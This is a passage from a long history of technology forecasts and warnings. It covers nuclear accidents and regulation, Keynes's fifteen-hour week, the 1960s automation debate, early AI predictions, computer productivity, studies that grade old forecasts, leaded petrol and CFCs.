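At Three Mile Island part of the reactor core melted, but little radiation escaped. In 1986 the explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months. Fallout later caused thousands of thyroid cancers, most of them treatable, and the authorities relocated more than 300,000 people. In 2011 a tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three cores melted. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation, but about 2,300 people died from the strain of evacuation and displacement.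 The government now estimates the cost at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. Brookhaven's worst-case estimate was therefore roughly right about the scale of the deaths but too low on the cost.

Engineers underestimated how often accidents would happen. A government-sponsored study of 1975 put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the time of Fukushima, reactors worldwide had run for a combined total of about 14,500 years, with three major accidents, or about one per 4,800 years of operation. However, the study covered American designs, and Chernobyl's was very different.

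Coal has been far deadlier than nuclear power. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data estimates that coal kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity, nearly all through air pollution, while nuclear power kills 0.03. She counts only 433 deaths from Chernobyl. Nobody can identify the cancers that small doses of radiation caused among millions of people, and estimates of the eventual toll range from 4,000 among those most exposed to 60,000 worldwide. With 60,000 deaths, nuclear power's death rate would be about 0.6 per terawatt-hour, a fortieth of coal's.

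Fear of nuclear power has therefore caused deaths where coal replaced reactors. In 2022 Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's decision to close reactors after Fukushima led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution. Opponents were right that a serious accident could happen, but they wrongly thought nuclear power was more dangerous than coal.

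Used reactor fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years. It has done little known harm in civilian storage, although a tank of waste from Soviet weapons production exploded in the Urals in 1957 and forced more than 10,000 people from their homes. Governments have found choosing a permanent site much harder than storing the fuel safely. The American government promised to start collecting used fuel from utilities by 1998. It still has nowhere to put the fuel and has paid utilities billions of dollars in compensation.

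### Scientists, bombs and international control

Some of the scientists who promoted atomic power had also warned about atomic weapons. In June 1945 seven scientists at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, sent the government what became known as the Franck Report. The Franck Report predicted that secrecy would not prevent an arms race, and that other countries could overcome the American lead in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The report also urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. Four scientific advisers, including Oppenheimer, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. Glenn Seaborg, one of the seven, chaired the AEC from 1961 to 1971 and promoted reactors enthusiastically.

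In March 1946 Oppenheimer and other advisers to the State Department proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. They reasoned that reactors and bombs use much the same materials, so inspectors alone could not keep rival national programmes peaceful. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of this proposal to the United Nations in June. Under the Baruch Plan, no country could veto punishment for cheating, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and was already building its own. The two governments never agreed, and a more generous American offer might not have changed that, because Stalin was so committed to getting a bomb.

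President Dwight Eisenhower tried a looser arrangement in 1953, offering other countries help with peaceful atomic energy. In September 1956 Strauss (1956) welcomed delegates to the founding conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency and spoke of spreading "the bounties of the beneficent atom." The agency began work in 1957, with the job of promoting atomic energy and checking that countries did not divert its help to weapons. Some people now propose it as a model for governing AI. Peaceful help could still lead to a bomb, as it did in India. Canada had agreed in 1956 to give India a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India used the reactor's plutonium in its first nuclear test in 1974.

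The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. The five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 could keep them but promised to negotiate disarmament. Other members promised never to acquire them and to accept the agency's inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

President John F. Kennedy said in March 1963 that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975 unless efforts to stop the spread succeeded. There were six in 1970, counting Israel, which has never admitted having nuclear weapons, and there are nine now. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

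Kennedy's forecast was too high, but it is hard to call it a false alarm, because he made it conditional and governments acted on it. The treaty is only part of the reason that fewer countries built bombs than he forecast. American military protection gave West Germany and Japan less reason to build them, and American pressure stopped weapons work in Taiwan and South Korea. Inspectors also missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq until after the 1991 Gulf War. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

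The arms race that the Franck group feared did happen, and the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads by 1986. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but the weapons still exist, so it is too early to call warnings of nuclear war false alarms.

### Promoter and regulator

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 created a private nuclear power industry, as Holl, Anders and Buck (1985) recount in *The United States' Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*. It also made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging that industry and keeping it safe. In 1965, Brookhaven scientists updated their accident study for larger reactors and found that the worst accident might kill 45,000 people. The AEC did not publish the results and released the papers only in 1973, under legal pressure. By then, some of its own safety researchers had publicly questioned whether emergency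 cooling systems would work.

Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and made a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission responsible for safety and a separate agency responsible for development. The Three Mile Island accident happened four years after the new commission opened, and the presidential inquiry found that the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced some of the commission's work.

Until 2012, Japan kept its nuclear safety agency inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary inquiry called Fukushima a man-made disaster and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, who had known that the site was vulnerable to a large tsunami.

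A regulator responsible only for safety may instead be too strict, since the public will blame it for an accident but not for deaths from the coal that a reactor would have replaced. In 2024 Congress ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission statement to say that licensing should not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

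## Automation and computers, 1930 to 1995

Unlike atomic energy, computers became a general-purpose technology. Before most people had seen a computer, some writers promised that automatic machines would give everyone leisure, while others warned that the machines would put millions out of work. Both groups believed that a rich economy would soon need very little human labour.

### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

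As the Great Depression was beginning, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) that the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high by 2030. He reasoned that the stock of capital would be about seven and a half times as large in a century if it grew by 2 per cent a year, and that technical efficiency was improving by more than 1 per cent a year.

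Keynes linked income to leisure by distinguishing absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which they feel only because they want to be superior to others. He admitted that relative needs might be insatiable. But he expected rich countries to satisfy absolute needs within a century, after which people would prefer to spend their energy on other things. Most would still need to work a little to feel content, so they would share out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. He called unemployment caused by machines "a temporary phase of maladjustment", and worried more that people trained to strive would not know how to enjoy themselves.

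Keynes's income forecast assumed no important wars or increase in population. It came true even though the world then fought its largest war and its population roughly quadrupled. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, found that British output per person in 2011 was just over five times its 1931 level. Bibow (2024), in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, judges that the rich countries are on track to reach or exceed Keynes's figure by 2030.

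Working hours fell much less than a fifteen-hour week would require. British men in work averaged about 2,500 hours a year in 1931 and 1,840 in 2011, while fifteen hours a week would be 780.

Keynes's forecast looks more accurate if one counts working hours over a whole life. Crafts estimates that a man aged twenty in 1931 could expect to spend 38.5 per cent of his remaining waking hours in paid work, compared with 22.8 per cent for a man aged twenty in 2011. Expected hours outside paid work rose by 58 per cent, and more than two-thirds of that gain came in retirement. But retirement grew longer mainly because men lived longer, so medicine and public health probably contributed more to the gain than machines did. Men also spent some of the extra time on housework, as more of their wives took jobs.

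### Why people kept working

The simplest explanation is that people found new things to want. By Crafts's figures, British workers in 2011 could have produced the average income of 1931 by working about seven hours a week. Few people would choose to do that, because they would have to give up central heating, cars and most of modern medicine.

People may also value work more than Keynes thought. In a 2017 study, David Cesarini and colleagues found that Swedish lottery winners cut their yearly earnings by only about 1 per cent of the prize. Crafts reports that by 2014 highly educated British men, who could best afford leisure, were working slightly longer hours than men with little education, a reversal of the pattern forty years earlier.

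Inequality may also lengthen working hours, since the relative needs Keynes described grow when the rich pull further ahead. Samuel Bowles and Yongjin Park compared ten rich countries between 1963 and 1998 and found that people worked longer hours in the countries and periods with more unequal incomes.

The last explanation is bargaining power. Americans and West Germans worked similar hours in the early 1970s, but by 2023 American workers averaged about 1,800 hours a year and German workers about 1,340. The German metalworkers' union struck for seven weeks in 1984 over shorter hours and won a 35-hour week that took full effect in 1995. In the United States, the Senate passed a bill for a thirty-hour week in 1933, but it never became law. Economists disagree about how much of the gap is due to unions and how much to Germany's higher taxes, which make extra work less rewarding. Part-time work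 also lowers the German average.

New wants cannot explain why Americans work longer hours than Germans, because both can buy the same goods. But even Germans average about 26 hours a week over the year, so stronger unions alone would not have brought working hours close to Keynes's forecast.

### The automation scare

Fear of automation also grew after the Second World War. In 1950 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that automatic machines would cause unemployment that made the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke", according to a history of the debate in The American Interest. American unemployment rose from 5.0 per cent in June 1959 to 7.1 per cent in May 1961. President Kennedy asked Congress to retrain several hundred thousand workers in the same speech in which he proposed landing a man on the moon (Conversable Economist, 2014).

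In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of writers, academics and activists that included the chemist Linus Pauling, sent a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson. It described revolutions in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The committee argued that most people could buy goods only if they had jobs, so as machines replaced workers, those workers would buy less, and factories would stand idle while people went without. It therefore wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right, with large programmes of teaching, housing and public works during the transition.

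As evidence, the committee noted that output per hour had grown by more than 3.5 per cent a year since 1960 while unemployment stayed at or above 5.5 per cent. It calculated that private industry, by its own efforts, had provided only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962, and expected it to create no significant number in the coming years. But private employers added more than nine million jobs between 1964 and 1969.

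Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress that August. Its fourteen members included union leaders, company presidents and the economist Robert Solow. *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the commission's report, rejected the idea that machines would soon make paid work obsolete ("We dissent from this view") and blamed high unemployment on weak demand. It calculated that if output per hour grows by 2.8 per cent a year and the labour force by 1.9 per cent, while hours per worker fall by 0.4 per cent, output must grow by about 4.3 per cent to keep unemployment steady. The commission found that just 0.4 percentage points more growth a year would have stopped unemployment from rising between 1953 and 1960. Growth sped up after 1960, helped by a tax cut in 1964, and unemployment fell to about 4 per cent.

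Ben Seligman, who had signed the memorandum, had already objected to this kind of argument in *Automation and the State*, published in Commentary, writing that even 6 per cent growth was creating no jobs for the displaced, the young and the unskilled. The commission compared the labour market to a queue, with the least educated at the back, and argued that employers would reach them once demand was strong enough. In 1965 unemployment fell from 7.6 to 5.9 per cent among people with eight years of schooling or less, but only from 1.5 to 1.4 per cent among college graduates. That is good evidence against Seligman's claim, although by then the Vietnam War was also raising demand.

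The prediction of mass unemployment was wrong. The commission projected that 88.7 million people would be in work in 1975, and the actual number was 85.8 million. But the commission was too confident that governments could keep unemployment low by managing demand. In 1975 unemployment was 8.5 per cent and inflation was about 9 per cent.

The commission acknowledged that machines displaced some people. The number of farmers and farm workers fell from 8.2 million to 4.8 million between 1947 and 1964, and many who left had little schooling and faced racial discrimination in the cities. The commission proposed 500,000 public jobs for people who could not find other work, and asked Congress to study a guaranteed minimum income. It therefore disagreed with the memorandum mainly about the diagnosis. Congress later paid for some temporary public jobs but never enacted a general income guarantee.

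The commission's figures also show that Americans were taking little of the gain as leisure. Output per hour rose by about 80 per cent between 1947 and 1965, but average annual hours fell by only 8 per cent between 1947 and 1964. Even so, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener forecast in 1967 that lower-middle-class Americans would work only two-thirds as many hours in 2000 as in 1965. The American Interest notes that the average working week has hardly changed since.

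### What AI researchers expected

Some pioneers of artificial intelligence made bolder forecasts about what machines would be able to do. In the best known, Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do". The American Interest dates the remark to 1956, but it appears in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. The table lists it with forecasts by the mathematician Alan Turing, by Simon and his colleague Allen Newell, and by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

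| Forecast | Deadline | When machines did it |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: after five minutes of typed questions, an average judge will have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling machine from human | About 2000 | By 2024, when judges in one trial took GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue won a match against the champion |
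| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1967 | Arguably 1996, when a program proved a conjecture from the 1930s |
| Simon, 1965: machines will be capable of any work a man can do | 1985 | Not by December 2026 |
| Moravec, 1988: a $10 million computer will perform ten trillion operations a second | 2010 | 2003, for about $5 million |

Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. He did not say what would count as solving it, so his forecast cannot be scored.

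Intelligent behaviour arrived decades later than forecast, even though hardware reached the speed Moravec predicted ahead of his schedule. He estimated the power of a human brain at ten trillion operations a second, but the machine that reached that speed in 2003 came nowhere near human ability. Hardware that fast could not produce intelligent behaviour until researchers knew what programs to run on it.

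Simon did not expect mass unemployment. In 1966 he complained in a letter to the *New York Review of Books* that the "bogeyman of automation" consumed "worrying capacity that should be saved for real problems." He was right about the next two decades, but the machines he had forecast did not arrive in that time, so his belief that people would still find work alongside machines that could do everything was never tested.

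### Computers and the productivity figures

In July 1987 Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American businesses had spent heavily on computers, but output per hour outside farming grew by about 1.5 per cent a year between 1973 and 1995, compared with nearly 3 per cent in the previous quarter-century.

One reason was that computers were still a small part of the economy. The economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel calculated in 1994 that computers made up only about 2 per cent of the value of American businesses' equipment and buildings. Statisticians also found it hard to measure output in banking and other services that used many computers. And firms had to reorganise before they gained much from computers, as factory owners had with electric motors and as the productivity J-curve would suggest.

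Productivity growth then rose to about 3 per cent a year between 1995 and 2004. Oliner and Sichel attributed about two-thirds of the acceleration in the late 1990s to making and using information technology. Part of the gain came from rapid improvements in computers, and part from shops and wholesalers that used them to reorganise their stock and deliveries. The surge began about 44 years after the first commercial computers, a delay similar to electricity's.

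It was also short, and growth fell back to around 1.5 per cent a year for the next fifteen years. In 2014 Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues found that, outside the computer industry itself, manufacturers that invested heavily in information technology saw little productivity gain from it after the late 1990s. Where their output per worker did rise faster, it was because they cut jobs even more quickly than their output fell. The delay before computers raised productivity therefore explains only part of Solow's puzzle.

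### Routine jobs and middle wages

The effect on particular jobs was easier to see. In 2003 Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers of the time could do only tasks that a programmer could reduce to explicit rules. Computers could replace bookkeepers, typists and some machine operators, and they made managers and engineers more productive. They could do little of the work of cleaners or care workers, who have to see, move and respond to people. Much of the routine work was in the middle of the pay range. Industries that adopted computers faster also moved away from routine tasks faster, and the three economists estimated that this could explain 60 per cent of the shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998.

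Economists disagree about how much computers affected wages. Alan Krueger found in 1993 that Americans who used computers at work earned 10 to 15 per cent more than similar people who did not. John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke later found nearly as large a premium among German workers who used pencils or worked sitting down. Using a pencil is unlikely to raise a worker's pay, so the extra pay probably reflected the kind of people who had desk jobs.

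Timing is another difficulty in attributing wage inequality to computers. David Card and John DiNardo pointed out in 2002 that American wage inequality rose mostly in the early 1980s and then levelled off, although computers kept improving and spreading. The federal minimum wage lost about 30 per cent of its buying power in the 1980s. Unions were shrinking too, and Bruce Western and Jake Rosenfeld estimated in 2011 that their decline explained between a fifth and a third of the growth in inequality. Imports also closed some factories.

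In a 2022 study, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo attributed 50 to 70 per cent of the change in the American wage structure since 1980 to automation. They compared hundreds of groups of workers and found that wages fell furthest behind among those who had done routine work in industries that automated quickly. Many of these workers had also belonged to unions or competed with imports, so the shares that different studies attribute to automation, declining unions and import competition overlap.

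Maarten Goos, Alan Manning and Anna Salomons found that middle-paid jobs shrank as a share of employment in all sixteen Western European countries they studied between 1993 and 2010. Yet wage inequality hardly rose in France, which had a high minimum wage and collective agreements that covered most workers. Technology seems to explain the decline in middle-paid jobs' share of employment better than it explains changes in wage inequality.

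### How much innovators kept

The economist William Nordhaus estimated that, despite growing inequality, the inventors and owners of new technology in the postwar United States kept very little of its benefits. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* gives his figure as about 2.2 per cent of the total surplus from innovation in the non-farm business economy.

A firm that finds a cheaper way to make something can lower its price or keep the saving as profit. If innovators kept nothing, prices would fall as far as costs. Nordhaus compared productivity, prices and profits across the economy to estimate how much of the saving innovators kept. He put their initial share at 7 per cent and judged that this extra profit shrank by about 20 per cent a year as rivals caught up.

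Suppose an invention saves $100 a year forever. The innovator keeps $7 in the first year and $5.60 in the second, and the amount continues to fall by a fifth each year, for a total of about $35. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the innovator's share of the total value is 2.3 per cent, close to Nordhaus's result. At 5 per cent it is 1.4 per cent, because distant savings count for more. The exact share depends on the assumptions, but it stays small unless innovators can hold off competitors for much longer.

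Nordhaus used his estimate to question the stock market boom of the late 1990s. He calculated that if internet-era firms could keep 90 per cent of the gains they created, their value might rise by $6 trillion, roughly the increase seen between 1995 and 2000. Investors had no historical reason to expect firms to keep that much. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), Nordhaus estimated the share separately for major industries and again found that innovators captured only a tiny fraction of the gains.

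The estimate is an average over the whole economy, so a firm with a lasting monopoly could keep a far larger share. The total also includes gains from public research and ideas that nobody owned, which lowers the innovators' share. It leaves out harms, such as pollution, that do not appear in output figures.

Nordhaus did not measure how everyone else divided the other 98 per cent. When a bank replaced clerks with a computer, the saving could go to its customers, its shareholders or its remaining staff, and the total saving could be large even if the clerks never earned as much again. The Economic Policy Institute, a research group close to American unions, calculates that output per hour rose more than three times as much as a typical worker's hourly pay between 1979 and 2019. Part of that gap comes from adjusting pay and output for inflation with different price indexes, an issue that also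 arises in the argument over British wages during the Industrial Revolution.

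## Scoring old forecasts and old warnings

Famous predictions cannot show how often forecasters were right, so since the 1970s researchers have collected old predictions in bulk and checked each one. Their accuracy scores for long-range technology forecasts range from 14 to about 80 per cent, and much of that spread comes from differences in how they chose and graded the forecasts.

### Machines and their effects

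Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Specialists in a technology predicted it no better than other people did. Wise also found that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions of technical change. His figures are the most direct evidence that the social effects of a technology are harder to forecast than the technology itself.

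In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool gathered predictions about the telephone's social effects, mostly from before the Second World War, and asked which had come true and why. According to Elon University, people had expected the telephone to help democracy and grassroots organisers, let people move out of the cities, and change how armies fought. Some journalists and reformers predicted that it would defeat crime, a claim neither the telephone companies nor the police had made.

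Pool found that the best forecasts came from people who understood both the equipment and the market for it. In 1878 Alexander Graham Bell told investors that wires from homes and shops would meet at a central office, which could connect any two of them. This was both a capability forecast and a business plan, and telephone companies built almost exactly what he described.

The social effects were harder to predict because the telephone often had opposite effects. It let people live and work further from city centres. But in 1908 John Carty, chief engineer of AT&T, pointed out that skyscrapers also depended on it, because without telephones messengers would have filled the lifts. So people who predicted emptier city centres and people who predicted more crowded ones could both have found evidence.

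Pool himself made predictions in a 1968 book about the year 2018. He expected that storing information in computers would be cheaper than storing it on paper, and that a researcher at a console could combine people's purchases with their school and social security records. He asked whether the researcher would have the legal right to do this, but declined to answer. The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* reports the historian Jill Lepore's judgment that most of the machines in the whole book had arrived, and that most had consequences "wildly different" from those expected. Lepore did not count the predictions, but her impression agrees with Wise's result.

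### A hundred innovations by 2000

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who wrongly forecast much shorter working hours, also listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked a panel to grade the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, explains that eight experts rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for "What were they thinking?" A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

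The rule for passing was strict. If six judges gave a forecast 2, meaning a good prediction that had come true, and the other two gave it 3, meaning "not yet", the average was 2.25 and the forecast failed. About 45 per cent of the forecasts passed. The judges gave their best marks to forecasts such as cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst rated.

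About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, while no other field did better than about half. Albright's explanation is that these technologies were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. That trend was little help in predicting what programs would be able to do, as Herbert Simon's forecasts about artificial intelligence had shown.

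Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates behind their list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean they expected at least ninety of the hundred innovations to arrive, which would make them extremely overconfident. The wording allows a milder reading, but in support of his own, he points out that they gave a separate list of less likely innovations, some with odds as high as five to one in favour.

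### Lasers, tanks and a novel

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reached a much more encouraging result. They took 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the forecasts they felt qualified to judge, giving partial credit for partly correct ones. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, communications and other information technology averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

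The rule was generous in counting a forecast as entirely true if anyone in the world had tested a complete working system, put one on sale or used one experimentally, even if few people had bought one. That standard suits an army deciding what to research, but most promises about technology depend on widespread use.

Kott and Perconti also left out statements too vague to judge and did not count important technologies that all five sources had missed. Their list included pairs of nearly opposite forecasts, so one of each pair was likely to score well. For example, it included forecasts that aircraft would carry powerful laser weapons and that laser weapons would not be available. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), they repeated the figure of 76 per cent "or better" and recommended such forecasts to NATO's research planners.

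Kott and Perconti noted that a 2013 study by Shannon Fye and colleagues had found that only 14 per cent of technology forecasts looking eleven or more years ahead were successful. Fye's team counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened close to the predicted date, a test that Kott and Perconti did not apply.

### The 30 per cent rule

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) gives the clearest account of that test. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy commissioned this follow-up from the same consultancy and chose the documents, which included reports from the United Nations, NASA and the Club of Rome. Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts with horizons of ten years or more and was able to determine the outcomes of 435.

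A forecast succeeded if its predicted date was off by no more than 30 per cent of the forecast's length, in either direction. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was ten years long, so it had a margin of three years and succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. If the event happened in 1995, the forecast failed, even though the thing predicted existed by 2000.

By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts succeeded, or 35 per cent. Forecasts of more than twenty years did as well as those of ten, with 36 per cent successful against 34, partly because the rule gives longer forecasts a wider margin of error. A ten-year forecast had to be right to within three years, while a forecast made in 1967 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened at any time from about 1990 to 2010.

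Forecasters got 47 of 128 forecasts right about technology and 56 of 135 about population, but only 17 of 91 about the economy. This partly supports Wise's finding that the effects of technology are harder to predict than the technology itself. Population is the exception, probably because most of the people who will be adults in twenty years have already been born.

Mullins also found that forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 48 per cent of the time, and those based on asking experts only 16 per cent. The comparison is weak because nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Some of the report's predictions had already come true when the experts made them. They expected soldiers to have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984, but the American army had used the bazooka since 1942.

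### Why the scores disagree

| Study | Forecasts scored | What counted as correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, for the year 2000 | Average rating of 2 or lower from eight judges | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, for the year 2020 | A working system anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts of 11 years or more | Event close to the predicted date | 14% |
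| Mullins, all subjects | 435, of 10 years or more | Event within 30 per cent of the forecast's length | 35% |
| Mullins, technology only | 128, of 10 years or more | The same | 37% |

Fye and Mullins used the same margin of 30 per cent, yet long-range technology forecasts did more than twice as well in Mullins's sample. The difference must therefore come mainly from which documents the researchers read and which forecasts they could check.

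Some authors choose which forecasts to score in a way that almost determines the result. The Christian Science Monitor's *Flawed Forecasts* reports that Steven Schnaars concluded in *Megamistakes*, a book about failed forecasts, that only about 20 per cent of technological forecasts prove accurate. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that Paul Crabtree reviewed the predictions H. G. Wells published in 1901 and found about 80 per cent at least partly right. But Wells is one of the few forecasters of 1901 whom people still read.

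When a forecast is vaguely worded, its score depends largely on how the grader interprets it. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gives the example of a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. A grader has to decide how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable.

Even a precise forecast can be graded both right and wrong. Muehlhauser quotes a 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level that year was about 370, so the forecast was wrong as written. Under Mullins's rule it would be right, because the level passed 380 in about 2005, within the allowed window of roughly 1992 to 2008.

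### A strict grader and a lenient one

In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu graded the predictions of futurists from a list on Wikipedia, to avoid choosing them for their successes or failures. He judged 4 of 59 predictions by the inventor Ray Kurzweil correct, or 7 per cent. A business partner of Kurzweil's had cited the same set as evidence that Kurzweil was right 86 per cent of the time. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent, and the best score on the list was 10 per cent.

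The same year, Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, judged three science fiction writers more favourably. Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. Critics had replied that nobody can predict so far ahead, so he had a reason to hope that past futurists had done reasonably well. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction, and used only their non-fiction. The consultancy Arb Research found and scored hundreds of their predictions. Karnofsky concluded that Asimov and Clarke had got about half of theirs right, mostly at horizons of thirty years or more, and Heinlein about 35 per cent.

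Part of the gap comes from near misses. Arb sorted predictions into clearly right, clearly wrong, and a middle group of ambiguous cases and near misses. Karnofsky left out the middle group, while Luu left out only the ambiguous cases and counted near misses as wrong. Suppose a writer made 100 predictions, of which 30 were clearly right, 30 clearly wrong, 20 near misses and 20 too ambiguous to judge. Karnofsky's method gives a score of 30 out of 60, or 50 per cent, while Luu's gives 30 out of 80, or 37.5 per cent.

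Luu also rightly refused to score statements that something "may well" happen, since no outcome could contradict them. His strictness about dates is more debatable. He marked Kurzweil wrong for expecting telephones to translate speech in the early 2000s, though phones do translate speech now. The forecast was useless to an investor who needed the product by 2010, but it might have helped a government planning for the next half-century.

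People also disagree about whether a forecast came true. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years. The graders marked this wrong, and a reader objected in the comments on Karnofsky's essay. Yuri Gagarin orbited the earth in 1961, but ordinary people still could not buy a ticket in 1999. Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* used an AI model to regrade the predictions Asimov made in one newspaper article. Of the ten predictions that could be matched, the model gave seven the same score as Arb's graders, and it was generally harsher.

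Muehlhauser points out that researchers rarely know how hard the forecasts were, a problem that no grading rule can fix. Anyone can score 100 per cent by making easy predictions, such as that the world will still have wars. To measure skill, researchers would need to know what ordinary educated people expected at the time, or what a simple extension of past trends would have predicted, and hardly any of the old studies recorded either. Mullins reported that her forecasters beat random guessing, but Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the work, was not convinced by her model of random guessing.

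The comparisons within each study are more reliable than the overall scores, because the same judges used the same rule throughout. Albright found that forecasters did better on information technology than on other equipment, and so did Kott and Perconti. Only Wise directly compared predictions about machines with predictions about their effects, and the predictions he scored are the oldest.

### Leaded petrol

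Researchers have mostly studied warnings one case at a time. Leaded petrol is among the best documented cases. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking, which allowed more powerful and efficient designs. Garages began selling leaded petrol in February 1923.

Lead's dangers were known. In October 1922 William Mansfield Clark, a chemist at the US Public Health Service, warned of a serious menace to public health. When the surgeon general enquired, Midgley answered that streets would probably contain too little lead to detect, but admitted nobody had done experiments. In October 1924 five workers died after exposure at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, some after hallucinating, and several cities and states banned the fuel.

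The surgeon general held a conference on leaded petrol in May 1925. Frank Howard, speaking for the company that sold the lead additive, called it an apparent "gift of God". Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so slowly that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public noticed. A government committee then examined 252 drivers and garage workers over a few months. It found no good grounds for a ban, but said that longer exposure might produce different results and asked for further publicly funded study.

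Congress did not pay for the study. For the next four decades, most research on the subject came from Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory depended on money from the companies that made and sold the additive. By the late 1930s about 90 per cent of American petrol contained lead. The geochemist Clair Patterson, who had no connection with the industry, argued in 1965 that Americans had about a hundred times the natural amount of lead in their bodies.

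The American government began to remove lead from petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that car makers needed to meet limits on other pollutants. The average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78 per cent between the late 1970s and about 1990, though manufacturers also stopped using lead solder in food cans. The government banned leaded petrol for all road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. In 2022 Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated that childhood exposure to lead had lowered the average IQ of Americans then living by 2.6 points.

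The warnings of harm were therefore good, but the response to them was very poor. Henderson even predicted the delay. The decisive institutional choice was to leave follow-up research to the companies that made the product.

### The ozone layer

Midgley also helped to develop chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in 1928. They replaced refrigerator gases that were poisonous or flammable. By every test of the time they were a great improvement, and nobody foresaw the harm until 1974.

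In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, published a theory that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. The gases were so stable that they drifted up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light broke them apart and released chlorine. Each chlorine atom could then destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978, before anyone had measured an ozone loss clearly caused by them.

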